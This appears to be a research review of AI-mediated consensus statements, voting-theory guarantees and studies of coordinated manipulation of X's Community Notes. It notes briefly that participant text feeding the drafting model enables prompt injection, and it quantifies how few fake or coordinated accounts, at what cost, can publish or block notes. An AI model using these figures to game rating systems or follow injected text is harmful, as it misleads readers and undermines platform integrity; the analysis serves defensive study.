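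| Voting rule | Schulze | Guarantee minorities some influence, or protect the least satisfied person |
| End of the process | One round of critiques | Continue for more rounds |
| Aim | A statement the group endorses | A map of where people agree and disagree |

The question a group is given already limits what it can agree on. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) argues that the AI system was setting the political agenda, because a language model had generated the questions. That somewhat overstates the system's role, since researchers wrote the examples and removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, and an assembly could bring its own question. The removal of those questions is a more important limitation. Although the assembly discussed immigration and Brexit, the experiments provide less evidence about disputes in which people are abusive from the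 start.

A compromise cannot win unless it appears among the drafts. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that their system had no mechanism to make the drafts diverse, beyond excluding exact copies. Chooi and colleagues ask whether 16 sampled drafts and four finalists are enough to find common ground. The drafting model's input also includes everything participants write, which makes prompt injection possible.

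Errors in the predicted rankings matter especially because they misrepresent participants' preferences in the simulated election, which did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. Language models may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English, and the prediction model must infer how someone would rank 16 drafts from only a short text. Participants can reject a bad finalist when they vote, but they can't recover a draft that the simulated election discarded. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings during the session, or having the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure.

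The rule for combining preferences can change the winner even when every prediction is right. Suppose five people's predicted support for one draft, out of 10, is 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, while another draft gets 6 from everyone. The Schulze rule picks the first draft because four of the five people prefer it, and a rule that compares averages picks it too (7.4 against 6). A rule based only on the least satisfied person picks the second. Researchers tried both averages and the least satisfied person's score in a 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which ignore the strength of a preference, so people gain less by exaggerating.

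*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the same concern for the least satisfied person while the text is being written. It uses voting theory to choose among possible continuations a few words at a time, and judges the finished statement by how well it fits the person it fits worst. It measures fit by how surprising the statement is to a language model that stands in for that person, so it also relies on predicting what people would accept.

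Critics also question whether agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never argued for steering deliberation towards consensus. It adds that endorsement is not a sufficient test of quality, because participants also need to trace how the system has represented their contributions and to contest the result. The Habermas Machine's critique round allows some contesting, but participants cannot see how much weight their words were given. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a settled disagreement, and that someone may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. The endorsement figures are therefore harder to interpret, because they include both people who agree with a position and people who accept the statement as a fair summary.

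Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and some of their endorsement may also rest on trust in the algorithm. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a 2025 letter to Science that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method, according to a summary by the philosophy research group MINT, *Letter in Science (2025)*. People may accept a text more readily if they believe a neutral procedure produced it than if they know how many decisions lay behind it. Partly for that reason, Revel and Pénigaud want communities to use such outputs to guide discussion and never as binding decisions.

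### Does agreement favour vague statements?

A mediator that maximises endorsement might produce vague text, since people can agree on words that each of them reads differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on statements from Polis and the Habermas Machine. Raters judged whether each text permitted or prohibited a set of concrete cases. If x is the average judgement that the text permits a case, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone is sure of the same answer, 0.36 when x is 0.9, and 1 when judgements are evenly split. A text's ambiguity is its average disagreement over all the cases.

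The researchers expected ambiguous statements to win broader support but found no such relationship. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. Language models generated the cases and simulated the raters, and the team had checked the simulated scores against human judgements only for university speech policies, where the two correlated well. The result is reassuring about ambiguity, but clear statements can also lack substance.

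Bland statements remain a practical concern. Based on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that people on different sides typically agree more easily on abstract or inoffensive statements than on the concrete ones a peace agreement would need. It suggests scoring statements for concreteness as well as for agreement across the divide. It also calls for a final human vote on any compromise an AI system puts together, because the text may not match anything participants have already approved.

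The Habermas Machine includes such a vote, but for groups of about five. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that simply scaling up the procedure could yield short, bland statements that nobody could check against thousands of opinions. They proposed splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, drafting a statement for each table, merging those statements ten at a time, and then merging the ten results. Residents could inspect the text at every level, but a view could be lost at each merger. The researchers say the scheme still needs testing in real settings.

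## What can voting theory guarantee about common ground?

The experiments on the Habermas Machine measured how one rule performed with particular groups of people. Proofs in voting theory, also called social choice theory, establish what a rule will do for every possible set of ballots. Some of these guarantees concern strategic reporting, meaning whether people can gain by submitting a preference they do not hold. Others concern representation, meaning whose preferences the result must respect, and assume that ballots are honest. A proof that a system represents minorities fairly therefore does not show that it resists manipulation.

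### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by reporting a preference they do not hold. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any rule for choosing among several options has this property. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner and leaves nothing to chance.
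- At least three of the options can win.

Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or open to manipulation. If it is open to manipulation, there is at least one set of ballots for which a single voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

The nine-person Schulze election in the previous section shows what such a manipulation looks like. Statement A won, and two of the nine people ranked B first, C second and A last. If both had moved C to the top of their ballots, C would have beaten both A and B by 5 to 4, giving them their second choice instead of their last. This manipulation takes two people. The theorem implies that one person could manipulate some other election alone, but not that such elections are common, or that voters know enough about one another's ballots to recognise them.

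Allowing ties does little to prevent manipulation. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) relies on a later theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz, which considers optimists, who judge a set of tied winners by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. If every option can win outright, a rule that neither kind of voter can manipulate must be dictatorial.

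### Why a yes-or-no vote escapes, and a bridging score does not

A decision on one note has only two outcomes, publishing it or not, so the theorem does not apply. Suppose a rule counts "yes" and "no" votes on the note and is monotone, meaning extra support never hurts the note and extra opposition never helps it. Someone who wants the note published can then do no better than vote "yes", because that vote either makes no difference or changes the result in the direction they want. The same reasoning applies to people who don't want it published and vote "no", so the rule is strategyproof.

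The argument works for a simple majority and for a two-thirds threshold. It also works for a bridging rule with fixed camps, such as one that publishes a note when at least half of the council's supporters and at least half of its opponents approve. Requiring agreement across a divide is therefore compatible with honest voting. However, the guarantee assumes that nobody can choose their camp and that each person has one vote, so it doesn't cover someone who casts fifty "yes" votes from fifty accounts.

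Community Notes has no fixed camps. The software infers each rater's position and generosity from all their past ratings, so how someone rates one note changes their influence on others. Suppose two raters at position zero both mark a note "helpful", which counts as a rating of 1. If the first has the average generosity of 0.17, subtracting that and the overall mean of 0.17 leaves 0.66 of support for the note. If the second has marked down so many other notes that their generosity is −0.10, the same rating leaves 0.93. A person who cares about only one note therefore has a reason to rate other notes more harshly than they deserve, and Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that such a history would give a manipulator additional leverage. X also excludes habitual dissenters, which gives raters a reason to guess the outcome instead of reporting their view.

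The ratings of many notes therefore form one joint decision. Ten notes have 1,024 possible combinations of published and unpublished, and the argument for a single yes-or-no vote does not extend to choosing among them. Separate monotone votes on each note, with no shared history, would keep the guarantee for people who judge each note on its own, but X would lose the information it uses to tell one-sided support from broad support.

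### A "not helpful" rating can raise the score

Even with everyone's history held fixed, the Community Notes score is not monotone, meaning that a "not helpful" rating can raise it. Suppose three raters at positions −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6 all mark a note "helpful". If we leave out the penalties, the mean and generosity, the best-fitting line is flat, and its height at zero, which is the helpfulness score, is 1.00. A fourth rater at −1 then marks the note "not helpful". This pulls down the left end of the line, so the line slopes steeply upwards to the right, and its height at zero, where nobody has rated the note, rises to about 1.88.

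The penalties shrink this effect and sometimes reverse it. The table shows the result of adding the same "not helpful" rating in four cases. The last three cases subtract the mean and average generosity from every rating, as the real model does.

| Existing "helpful" ratings | Penalties | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | None | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 3 | Scaled to the note's own number of ratings | 0.30 | 0.60 |
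| 3 | As in X's system, scaled to the average note | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 60, at the same three positions | As in X's system | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In the last case, a "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised the score only to 0.31. Someone at −1 who found the note helpful and wanted it published would therefore do better to rate it "not helpful".

Selvam and colleagues derive the general condition. Their own example has existing raters centred on −0.5 who all find a note helpful, and a new rater at −1. A "not helpful" rating from the new rater leaves the score higher than a "helpful" one would if

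variance of existing positions < (−0.5) × (−1 + 0.5) − small penalty term ≈ 0.25

The effect occurs only if the existing raters cluster together and the newcomer is further out on the same side. With X's penalties, the subtracted term is about 1.8 divided by the number of existing ratings, so at least eight are needed. This is why the effect disappears with three raters and returns with sixty.

The researchers describe such cases as rare, and X would not publish the note in this one because all its ratings come from one side of zero. Still, the case rules out a guarantee that an honest "not helpful" rating always counts against a note. The score is an estimate for a neutral rater, and any rating can change the slope of the line used to make that estimate.

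A "helpful" rating can also lower a note's score, because each new rating raises the unexplained support the note needs by 0.40. A note with 20 ratings and 11.70 of unexplained support scores 11.70 / 28.97 = 0.404, which is enough to qualify. If a generous rater on the note's own side then marks it "helpful", the rating adds only 0.20, because 0.17 is subtracted for the mean, 0.45 for generosity and 0.18 for the product of the positions. The score falls to 11.90 / 29.97 = 0.397, and the note no longer qualifies.

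If ratings are treated as votes, this means that a sincere supporter would sometimes help a note more by staying silent. The effect can be defended as a normal property of averages, since a mediocre review lowers the average of an excellent film, and a "helpful" from someone who likes nearly everything is weak evidence. X applies a lower threshold of 0.39 to some published notes, which lets them stay published after small drops, but notes still waiting for publication have no such margin. Laprevotte avoids the problem with a rule that adds up support instead of averaging it, and proves that the rule is monotone as long as the estimates of raters' positions and generosity stay fixed.

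### The proportional veto core

An AI mediator chooses among many drafts, so it cannot rely on the exception for yes-or-no votes. Voting theory is more helpful on representation. Ianovski and Kondratev give the example of 100 people choosing among three options. Sixty rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. In a presidential election, a's clear majority may be a good reason to choose a. If the options are terms for ending an armed conflict, a is the worst choice for forty people and is unlikely to stop the fighting, whereas everybody ranks b first or second.

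In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group a number of vetoes in proportion to its size. With m options and n voters, a group of t voters can veto

⌈m × t / n⌉ − 1

options, which is the largest whole number below its proportional share. The forty voters' share is 3 × 40/100 = 1.2 options, so they get one veto. All 100 people together get two, so one option always survives. A group blocks an option if there is a set of others that all its members prefer, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core. Here the forty can strike out a, everyone together can block c because they all prefer b, and only b remains. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option.

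The veto core protects any set of people who agree on what they prefer, and nobody has to identify these groups in advance. Polis and Community Notes instead protect groups that their software detects in past votes. But the veto core's protection depends on having several options. With only two, such as publishing a note or leaving it unpublished, a group needs more than half the voters to get a single veto, which amounts to majority rule. The veto core is therefore much better suited to a mediator choosing among many possible drafts than to a decision about one note.

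Chooi and colleagues extended the idea to unlimited texts. A language model can write endless statements, so nobody can count how many a group prefers. They replace the count with a probability: how likely the model is to produce a statement from the preferred set. A group blocks a statement if the alternatives that all its members prefer have a total probability greater than

1 − (the group's share of voters) + ε

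The number ε (epsilon) is slack that makes blocking harder. Without slack, the core may be empty. For example, if everyone always prefers the next statement in an endless list, everyone together blocks each one. The smallest ε at which no group blocks a statement is its critical epsilon. A value of 0 means no group has a justified objection, and larger values mean the statement overrides a group more seriously.

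### The objection to the Schulze rule

Suppose ten voters consider ten equally likely statements. Seven rank statement C first, and three rank it last. The Schulze rule picks C because C beats every alternative by 7 to 3. The three opponents are 30% of the voters, so they can block C only if they all prefer more than 70% of the statements to it. They prefer all nine others, which is 90%, so they block it. They can no longer do so once ε reaches 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which is C's critical epsilon. Two of the three objectors would have to be disregarded before C became acceptable.

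Chooi and colleagues point out that the minority influence Tessler and colleagues measured is an average over their experiments, while a rule for finding common ground should protect the minority every time. They also see a flaw in the Schulze rule's main advantage here, that extra copies of a draft do not change the result. If a model produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule picks it. Under the veto core, the minority can easily block the insult because they prefer 99% of the statements to it.

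That protection depends on the model. In the ten-voter example, if the model wrote C 40% of the time, the three opponents would prefer only 60% of its output to C, which is too little to block it. Whoever chooses the model and its instructions therefore decides how much veto power a minority has in practice. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the distribution of statements. They suggest using a model with little political tuning, or drawing statements from the perspectives of randomly chosen voters.

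### How many statements and questions it takes

Chooi and colleagues prove that statements with a critical epsilon of at most ε always make up at least a share ε of the model's output. In the proof, each voter in turn removes their least-liked (1 − ε)/n of the remaining probability. The surviving statements have a total probability of at least ε, and no group can block any of them. Therefore, log(1/δ)/ε random drafts contain such a statement with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 30 drafts are enough.

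This partly answers whether the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts are enough. If the drafts are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a critical epsilon of 0.17 or less. With all 64 drafts behind the four finalists, that bound falls to about 0.05. But the machine still has to select that draft, and the Schulze rule may discard it.

Finding the acceptable statement is much harder than producing it. The researchers' method draws a large set of statements, repeatedly picks a random voter and removes the statement that voter likes least, then returns the last one left. The number of questions grows with 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions. If voters can only compare two statements at a time, they would need to make roughly 58 million comparisons.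 No group of people could do that, so in practice a model would have to predict the answers.

No method can improve much on the 1/ε² growth in the worst case. The proof uses two statements, each preferred by half the voters. The model generates one slightly more often than the other, and only that one belongs to the core. Identifying it is like working out which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

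### Tests on simulated voters

These bounds describe the worst case, and far smaller samples worked well in the researchers' simulations. For each of six political topics, they took descriptions of 100 fictional Americans and had the model gpt-5-mini write a statement for each person and rank all 100 statements as that person would. They ran each voting rule on only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the winner's critical epsilon for all 100 voters and 100 statements.

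The best rule was veto by consumption, which Ianovski and Kondratev devised to find a member of the core while treating all voters alike. All voters "eat" their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed, and the last option left wins. The rule's average critical epsilon was at most 0.0014 on every topic. The Schulze rule averaged 0.011 on abortion and between 0.003 and 0.004 on the other topics. Choosing the statement with the most first places was much worse, at 0.087 on abortion, and a random choice scored 0.061.

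The Schulze rule did about ten times worse than the best method but still fairly well. Its average of 0.011 in a population of 100 corresponds to about one voter, far below the 0.2 in the ten-voter example. The objection to the rule is right about what it can guarantee, but these simulations do not show it often overriding large minorities. They also do not show how the rule would do with real people, since one model both wrote and ranked the statements, and simulated voters may be less stubborn than real opponents.

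The model did much worse when it wrote the compromise itself for a group that leaned one way. The table gives the average critical epsilon on abortion, the topic with the largest differences.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model given 20 statements and voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
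| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

For conservative voters, three of the four kinds of model-written compromise were worse than a statement chosen at random. Chooi and colleagues had expected this, because developers tune language models to suit the general population. Describing the voters to the model helped most, but the resulting statements still had a far higher (worse) critical epsilon than those chosen by the voting rule veto by consumption. Compromises written by a model may therefore suit a national sample but not a local assembly.

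Ranking options is demanding for participants, and platforms such as Polis collect only "agree" and "disagree" votes. Converting these votes into rankings can go badly wrong. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with four options, a, b, c and d, and three voters who approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. If the conversion breaks ties so that each voter ranks a different one of b, c and d last, the only option left in the veto core is a, which nobody approves. The paper instead proposes a principle for approval votes. For example, if more than half the voters each approve at least half the options, at least one of those voters should approve the winner. Picking the option with the most approvals guarantees this only for groups larger than two-thirds of voters. The paper's alternative rules give more weight to people who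 approve many options, so a voter could gain weight by also approving options that have no chance of winning.

### Several statements instead of one

When a divided group has no good common statement, generative social choice, which combines voting theory with language models, can return a short list, or slate, that represents the different views in proportion. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) defines this for a slate of k statements and n people, with the people assigned to the statements in equal numbers. The slate is representative unless some group of at least n/k people would all rate the same other statement at or above some threshold, and all rate their assigned statements below that threshold. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view are entitled to a statement.

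The method looks for the statement whose lowest rating within some group of 20 people is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. The proof assumes that the model finds the best statement each time and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs of differing ratings.

In a trial on abortion policy, 100 US residents wrote down their views, and the system produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of hardship. A second sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For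 a slate that GPT-4o wrote without the voting procedure, the figure was 78. The procedure therefore added only a little, at least on a topic where opinions follow well-known lines.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold a view and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would cover everyone but make the views look equally common. The paper's rule gives nine-tenths of the words to the majority's view. The paper also proves how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be off by one point, a group has a valid complaint only when it prefers an alternative by more than two points. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the support that the best possible statements would, a group must be 25% larger to have a valid complaint.

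A slate treats minorities better than a single statement they reject, but it shows how opinion divides rather than where people agree, and each of its statements may be one that most participants oppose. An assembly could use a slate to set out the positions before looking for a compromise, but Community Notes could not use one to decide what to place under a post.

### Veto rules can be gamed too

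The veto core and the representative slate both guarantee groups representation based on the preferences that people report or a model predicts. Neither makes honest reporting the best strategy. Fish and colleagues write that their process still needs better protection against malicious input, and Boehmer and colleagues list manipulation among the risks of theirs.

Someone can misuse a veto by lying about which statement they like least. For example, Ana and Ben choose among statements P, Q and R, and each has one veto. Ana prefers P, then Q, then R, and Ben prefers Q, then P, then R. If both are honest, both block R, and P and Q tie. But Ana knows that Ben will block R. If she claims to like Q least, she blocks Q, Ben blocks R, and P wins. If Ben also lies, claiming to like P least, they block each other's favourites and R wins, although both like it least.

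This failure differs from the one in Community Notes because the veto core is monotone, meaning that extra support never hurts a statement in the core. Ana gains by choosing which statement to oppose, which is possible only with three or more options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a computer can quickly determine whether a pessimist such as Ana would gain from a false ballot. In 2020 they did not know whether an optimist could ever gain from one.

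They also cite more reassuring research on voters who take turns striking out options. Honesty may not be the best strategy, but equally sophisticated voters can be expected to choose an option that honest voting would also support. If Ana goes first and both think ahead, she strikes out Q, Ben has to strike out R to avoid his worst result, and P wins. P would also have won if both had been honest and Ben had gone first. The harm is greater when only some voters think ahead, or when voters gamble at the same time without knowing what the others will do. Ana's advantage came from knowing Ben's ranking, so a system that reveals ballots before voting ends makes this kind of manipulation easier.

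## How many coordinated raters does it take to publish or block a note?

Voting theory shows that a group can gain from false ratings, but not how large the group has to be. Researchers have estimated this size for Community Notes by adding hostile or fabricated ratings to real and simulated data. In these tests, fewer than ten extra ratings are often enough to publish a note that is already close to the main model's 0.40 threshold, and one or two can block a note that has only just passed it. The tests leave out most of X's other checks.

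### Why apparent opponents count for so much

Suppose 20 raters at position −0.5, all of average generosity, mark a note "helpful". With X's penalties, the note gets a score of 0.24 and a position of −0.61, so it fails both tests for publication. Eight more "helpful" ratings from the same position raise the score only to 0.26. Extra votes from one side have almost no effect here, though they would decide an ordinary poll.

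If the eight extra ratings come from raters at +0.5 instead, the score rises to 0.48 and the note's position moves to −0.12, so the note passes both tests. This is the right result when real opponents approve of a note, but the model relies only on past ratings, so it treats accounts that merely rate as opponents do, like the fifty in the library example, the same way.

Selvam and colleagues tested whether the weakness can be exploited in practice. They added 100 simulated accounts to a copy of X's public data and gave each a rating history designed to place it at a chosen point between −0.5 and +0.5. When they refitted the model, the accounts' positions ranged from −0.4 to +0.4, covering both sides of the axis. The result did not depend on a software bug, because any system that infers viewpoints from ratings alone will accept a made-up history if it is consistent enough.

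### How many ratings publish a note

To measure how easily a note could be promoted, the researchers defined its manipulation resistance score as the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift its helpfulness score over 0.40. Trying every combination of ratings would take too long, so their program adds the single most effective rating, recalculates the note's score and position, and repeats until the note passes 0.40. They ran it on X's data from late January 2025, using only notes less than two weeks old because X locks the status of older ones.

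The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings would lift over the threshold. In the first results column, the added raters can take only positions that the simulated accounts reached, while in the second they can take any position that real raters hold.

| Notes with a score below | Positions from −0.4 to +0.4 | Positions from −1 to +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 (clearly unhelpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
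| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so the table doesn't show how sharply the risk rises near the threshold. If about nine in ten notes score below 0.40, the figures imply that roughly half of the notes scoring between 0.24 and 0.40 could be promoted with fewer than ten ratings each.

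The scoring formula explains the pattern. If extra "helpful" ratings come from average raters whose positions balance out, a note with ten ratings and a score of 0.35 needs 4 of them to reach 0.40. A note with a hundred ratings and the same score needs 21, because each new rating shifts the average less. A note with ten ratings and a score of −0.05 needs 33. The program in the study finds more effective rater positions, so it can need fewer ratings, but the note's starting score and existing number of ratings matter in the same way.

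The 31.6% includes good notes as well as bad ones, because the replay records whether a note's status could change and X's data contains no independent verdict on a note's quality. Many notes just under the threshold are good but lack ratings, as Laprevotte found for a third of the unpublished notes he examined. The 10.7% for below-median notes comes closer to measuring harm, so Selvam and colleagues give it the most prominence. It is still imperfect because an accurate note can score poorly when only one side has rated it.

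The zero in the first row is reassuring only for notes that honest raters have already marked down. Readers don't have that protection against a false note that few people have seen.

The number of ratings needed hardly depends on placing accounts exactly. When the researchers moved each added rater to a random point within 0.15 of the intended position, it rose by at most one in 99% of cases. Their method may overstate the number, because choosing the best rating at each step doesn't always give the best combination. They also assumed every added rater was average in generosity, although a history of harsh ratings would make a later "helpful" rating count for more.

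Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and a fifth was an intern there. That gives them a motive to play down the weakness, but X's code and data are public, so other researchers can rerun the replay.

### What the $30 estimate covers

Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note with ten ratings costs $30.50. X requires a verified phone number for each account, and cheap prepaid plans in the United States cost about $3 a month, so ten accounts cost $30. Ten ratings at ten seconds each, paid at California's minimum wage, add 50 cents. The researchers assume that analyzing X's public data is free.

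This estimate covers one note under simplified conditions and leaves out some substantial costs. It includes only one month of phone service, but X requires accounts to be at least six months old, and keeping ten numbers for six months would cost $180. The 50 cents covers only the final ratings on the target note. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 other notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts at five cents a rating. Labour would then cost more than a month of phone service, unless the group automated the work.

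Reusing the accounts makes each note cheaper to target. Ten accounts that targeted 20 notes in a month would cost $1.50 a note in phone service. But the accounts would then rate many of the same notes, and X searches for accounts that do this. X also recalculates notes' scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that then do badly, so heavily reused accounts can lose their influence. These filters would raise the cost of a long campaign more than the cost of targeting a single note.

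The replay also assumes that nobody else rates the note after the group does. On X, later ratings can remove a published note, so the group would have to keep adding support. But removal takes time, and a false note that stays up for a few hours while the post's circulation peaks may do most of its damage before other raters take it down.

### Why blocking is easier

Near the threshold, a "not helpful" rating moves a note's score almost three times as far as a "helpful" one. Each new rating must add 0.40 of unexplained support to keep the note at the threshold. A "helpful" rating from an average rater at position zero adds 0.66, which is 0.26 more than required. A "not helpful" rating from the same person adds −0.34, which is 0.74 less than required.

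Published notes also tend to score close to the threshold. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, the notes that X published had a median score of 0.416 and a median of 57 ratings. For a note with exactly those values, one such "not helpful" rating lowers the score to 0.405, a second to 0.394 and a third to 0.383. Two ratings are therefore enough to take the note below 0.40, and three take it below the 0.39 threshold that X applies to some notes already on display.

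Laprevotte drew 10,000 notes that were waiting for publication and 10,000 that the main model would publish, then added one rating from each of up to 20 coordinated accounts. The accounts in this table already had rating histories.

| Coordinated accounts | Waiting notes promoted | Published notes blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
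| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

A single account could block nearly a quarter of the published notes, while five accounts together could promote only one waiting note in 25. New accounts were worse than established ones at blocking, and ten of them blocked 69.1% of published notes. Groups of up to five new accounts were also slightly worse at promoting notes, but ten new accounts promoted 32.1% of waiting notes, compared with 18.3% for ten established accounts.

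These percentages come from a simplified copy of X's scorer that lacked several of X's filters. At X's own settings, the copy passed only 59.7% of the notes that the real main model published. The simulation also kept every rater's position fixed. But the gap between the two columns is so large that moderate errors in the copy are unlikely to reverse it.

Selvam and colleagues also used their replay to test whether ratings could remove published notes. They found that a handful could take down many of them, but didn't give percentages. They cautioned that the replay may understate the number of ratings needed because of the lower 0.39 threshold, but that X's higher bar for notes with many reported problems could make blocking easier than the replay suggests.

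Coordinated raters can move the scores even of notes with many ratings. Goyal and colleagues used real ratings from May to October 2024 and formed 100 groups of established raters who leaned clearly to one side. Each group marked highly scored notes from the other side, all with at least 200 existing ratings, as "not helpful". Groups of 10 moved the notes' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, and groups of 80 by almost 0.6. The model should discount such predictable hostility, but it did so only in part. However, their baseline penalized scores and positions equally. X's heavier penalty on scores would probably attribute more of the hostility to the raters' positions, so the real effect may be smaller.

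### How many good notes are lost without any attack

Nobody knows which unpublished real notes deserved to appear, so researchers at Indiana University simulated both the notes and the raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a true position, and had 10,750 raters submit 1.84 million ratings, spread unevenly as they are on X. They then ran X's published code on the ratings and counted a note as lost if its true values met the test for publication but the software's estimates did not.

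In a small trial where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the software lost only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic, patchy ratings, it lost between 30% and 40% in the mildest setting and more than 40% in most others, even though every rater was honest. Missing ratings are probably the main cause, since a note with few ratings has to meet a higher standard. But the two trials also drew the notes' helpfulness from different ranges, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of missing ratings.

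The researchers then varied the raters' biases one at a time:

- When raters differed widely in generosity, the software lost more than 80% of helpful notes.
- When raters mostly rated notes from their own side, which the study calls in-group bias, it lost more helpful notes and published more unhelpful ones.
- When the notes themselves were strongly polarised, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful by their true values.
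- When raters mostly rated notes from the other side, both kinds of error fell, although the loss of helpful notes remained high.

Unlike polarisation among the notes, polarisation among the raters on its own slightly improved the quality of what the software published, as one would hope from a bridging system that looks for support on both sides. But polarisation among the raters also reduces the number of hostile raters needed.

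Good notes also go unpublished on X. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes about fifty notes that tried to correct a false viral claim that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. X published none of them because raters could not agree on verifiable facts. Readers can be left without a correction even when no one has coordinated the ratings.

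### What happens when some raters are hostile

The Indiana researchers next replaced some honest raters with bad ones, who marked helpful notes down. Some of the bad raters had no plan and marked down every helpful note. When these raters made up about 12% of all raters and always behaved this way, the software published only unhelpful notes.

Coordinated raters marked down only the helpful notes on one side and rated everything else honestly. This began to hurt the targeted notes when the coordinated raters made up about 5% of all raters, and at about 20% the software blocked every helpful note on that side. The share of that side's notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes on the other side were unaffected. Coordinated raters probably needed larger numbers than indiscriminate ones because their ratings followed the axis of disagreement, so the model could attribute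 some of their low ratings to partisanship.

Bias among the honest raters reduced the number of coordinated raters needed for an attack. Coordinated raters could block 90% of the targeted notes when they made up 5% to 19% of the population, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred notes from one side. The figure was 19% when the population had no polarisation and no preference for either side. A preference for the other side's notes reduced errors when everyone was honest but made the system easier to attack.

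In the simulations, X's filter for unreliable raters removed most of the bad ones while they were few. It failed when they reached around 12%, because by then they had changed the results that the filter uses as its standard. Against coordinated groups, it also removed more honest raters than bad ones. The researchers attribute the collapse to the filter's failure, but in their supplementary test, coordinated raters did about as much damage with the filter switched off as with it on. Repairing the filter alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

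The errors were both numerous and serious. When a quarter of the raters were coordinated, the published notes on the targeted side were on average less than half as helpful as the notes that should have been published. Without coordinated raters, the difference was about 1%.

### Which results apply to a live platform

The four studies differ in whom they imagine as the attacker and in what they hold fixed.

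| Study | Ratings | Hostile raters | Outcome measured | X's other safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* | Simulated | A random share of all raters | Share of helpful notes published | Filter for unreliable raters |
| Selvam and colleagues | Real, to January 2025 | Accounts that choose their position and their target | Whether the score passes 0.40 | None |
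| Laprevotte | Real, to August 2026 | Up to 20 accounts aimed at one note | Whether the note is published | Position limit and minimum support |
| Goyal and colleagues | Real, May to October 2024 | Groups of 10 to 80 open partisans | How far the score moves | None |

The Indiana percentages are more useful when converted to hostile ratings per note, because the simulation spread bad raters over the notes at random, whereas people on X choose what to rate. Simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, so 5% to 19% corresponds to between 5 and 17 hostile ratings on a typical target. That is similar to the numbers in Laprevotte's test, even though the two studies used different methods. A small group can therefore block a few chosen notes. Silencing a whole side of the debate would take a very large group, since 5% of the about 1.15 million raters in X's June 2025 data is roughly 58,000 accounts,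 which seems out of reach for most groups.

The simulated 30% to 40% loss without an attack transfers less well. It depends on how the researchers distributed helpfulness, generosity and positions, and they note that several combinations of settings reproduce the real mix of ratings. The direction of the error does carry over, because many well-rated notes also go unpublished in Laprevotte's real data.

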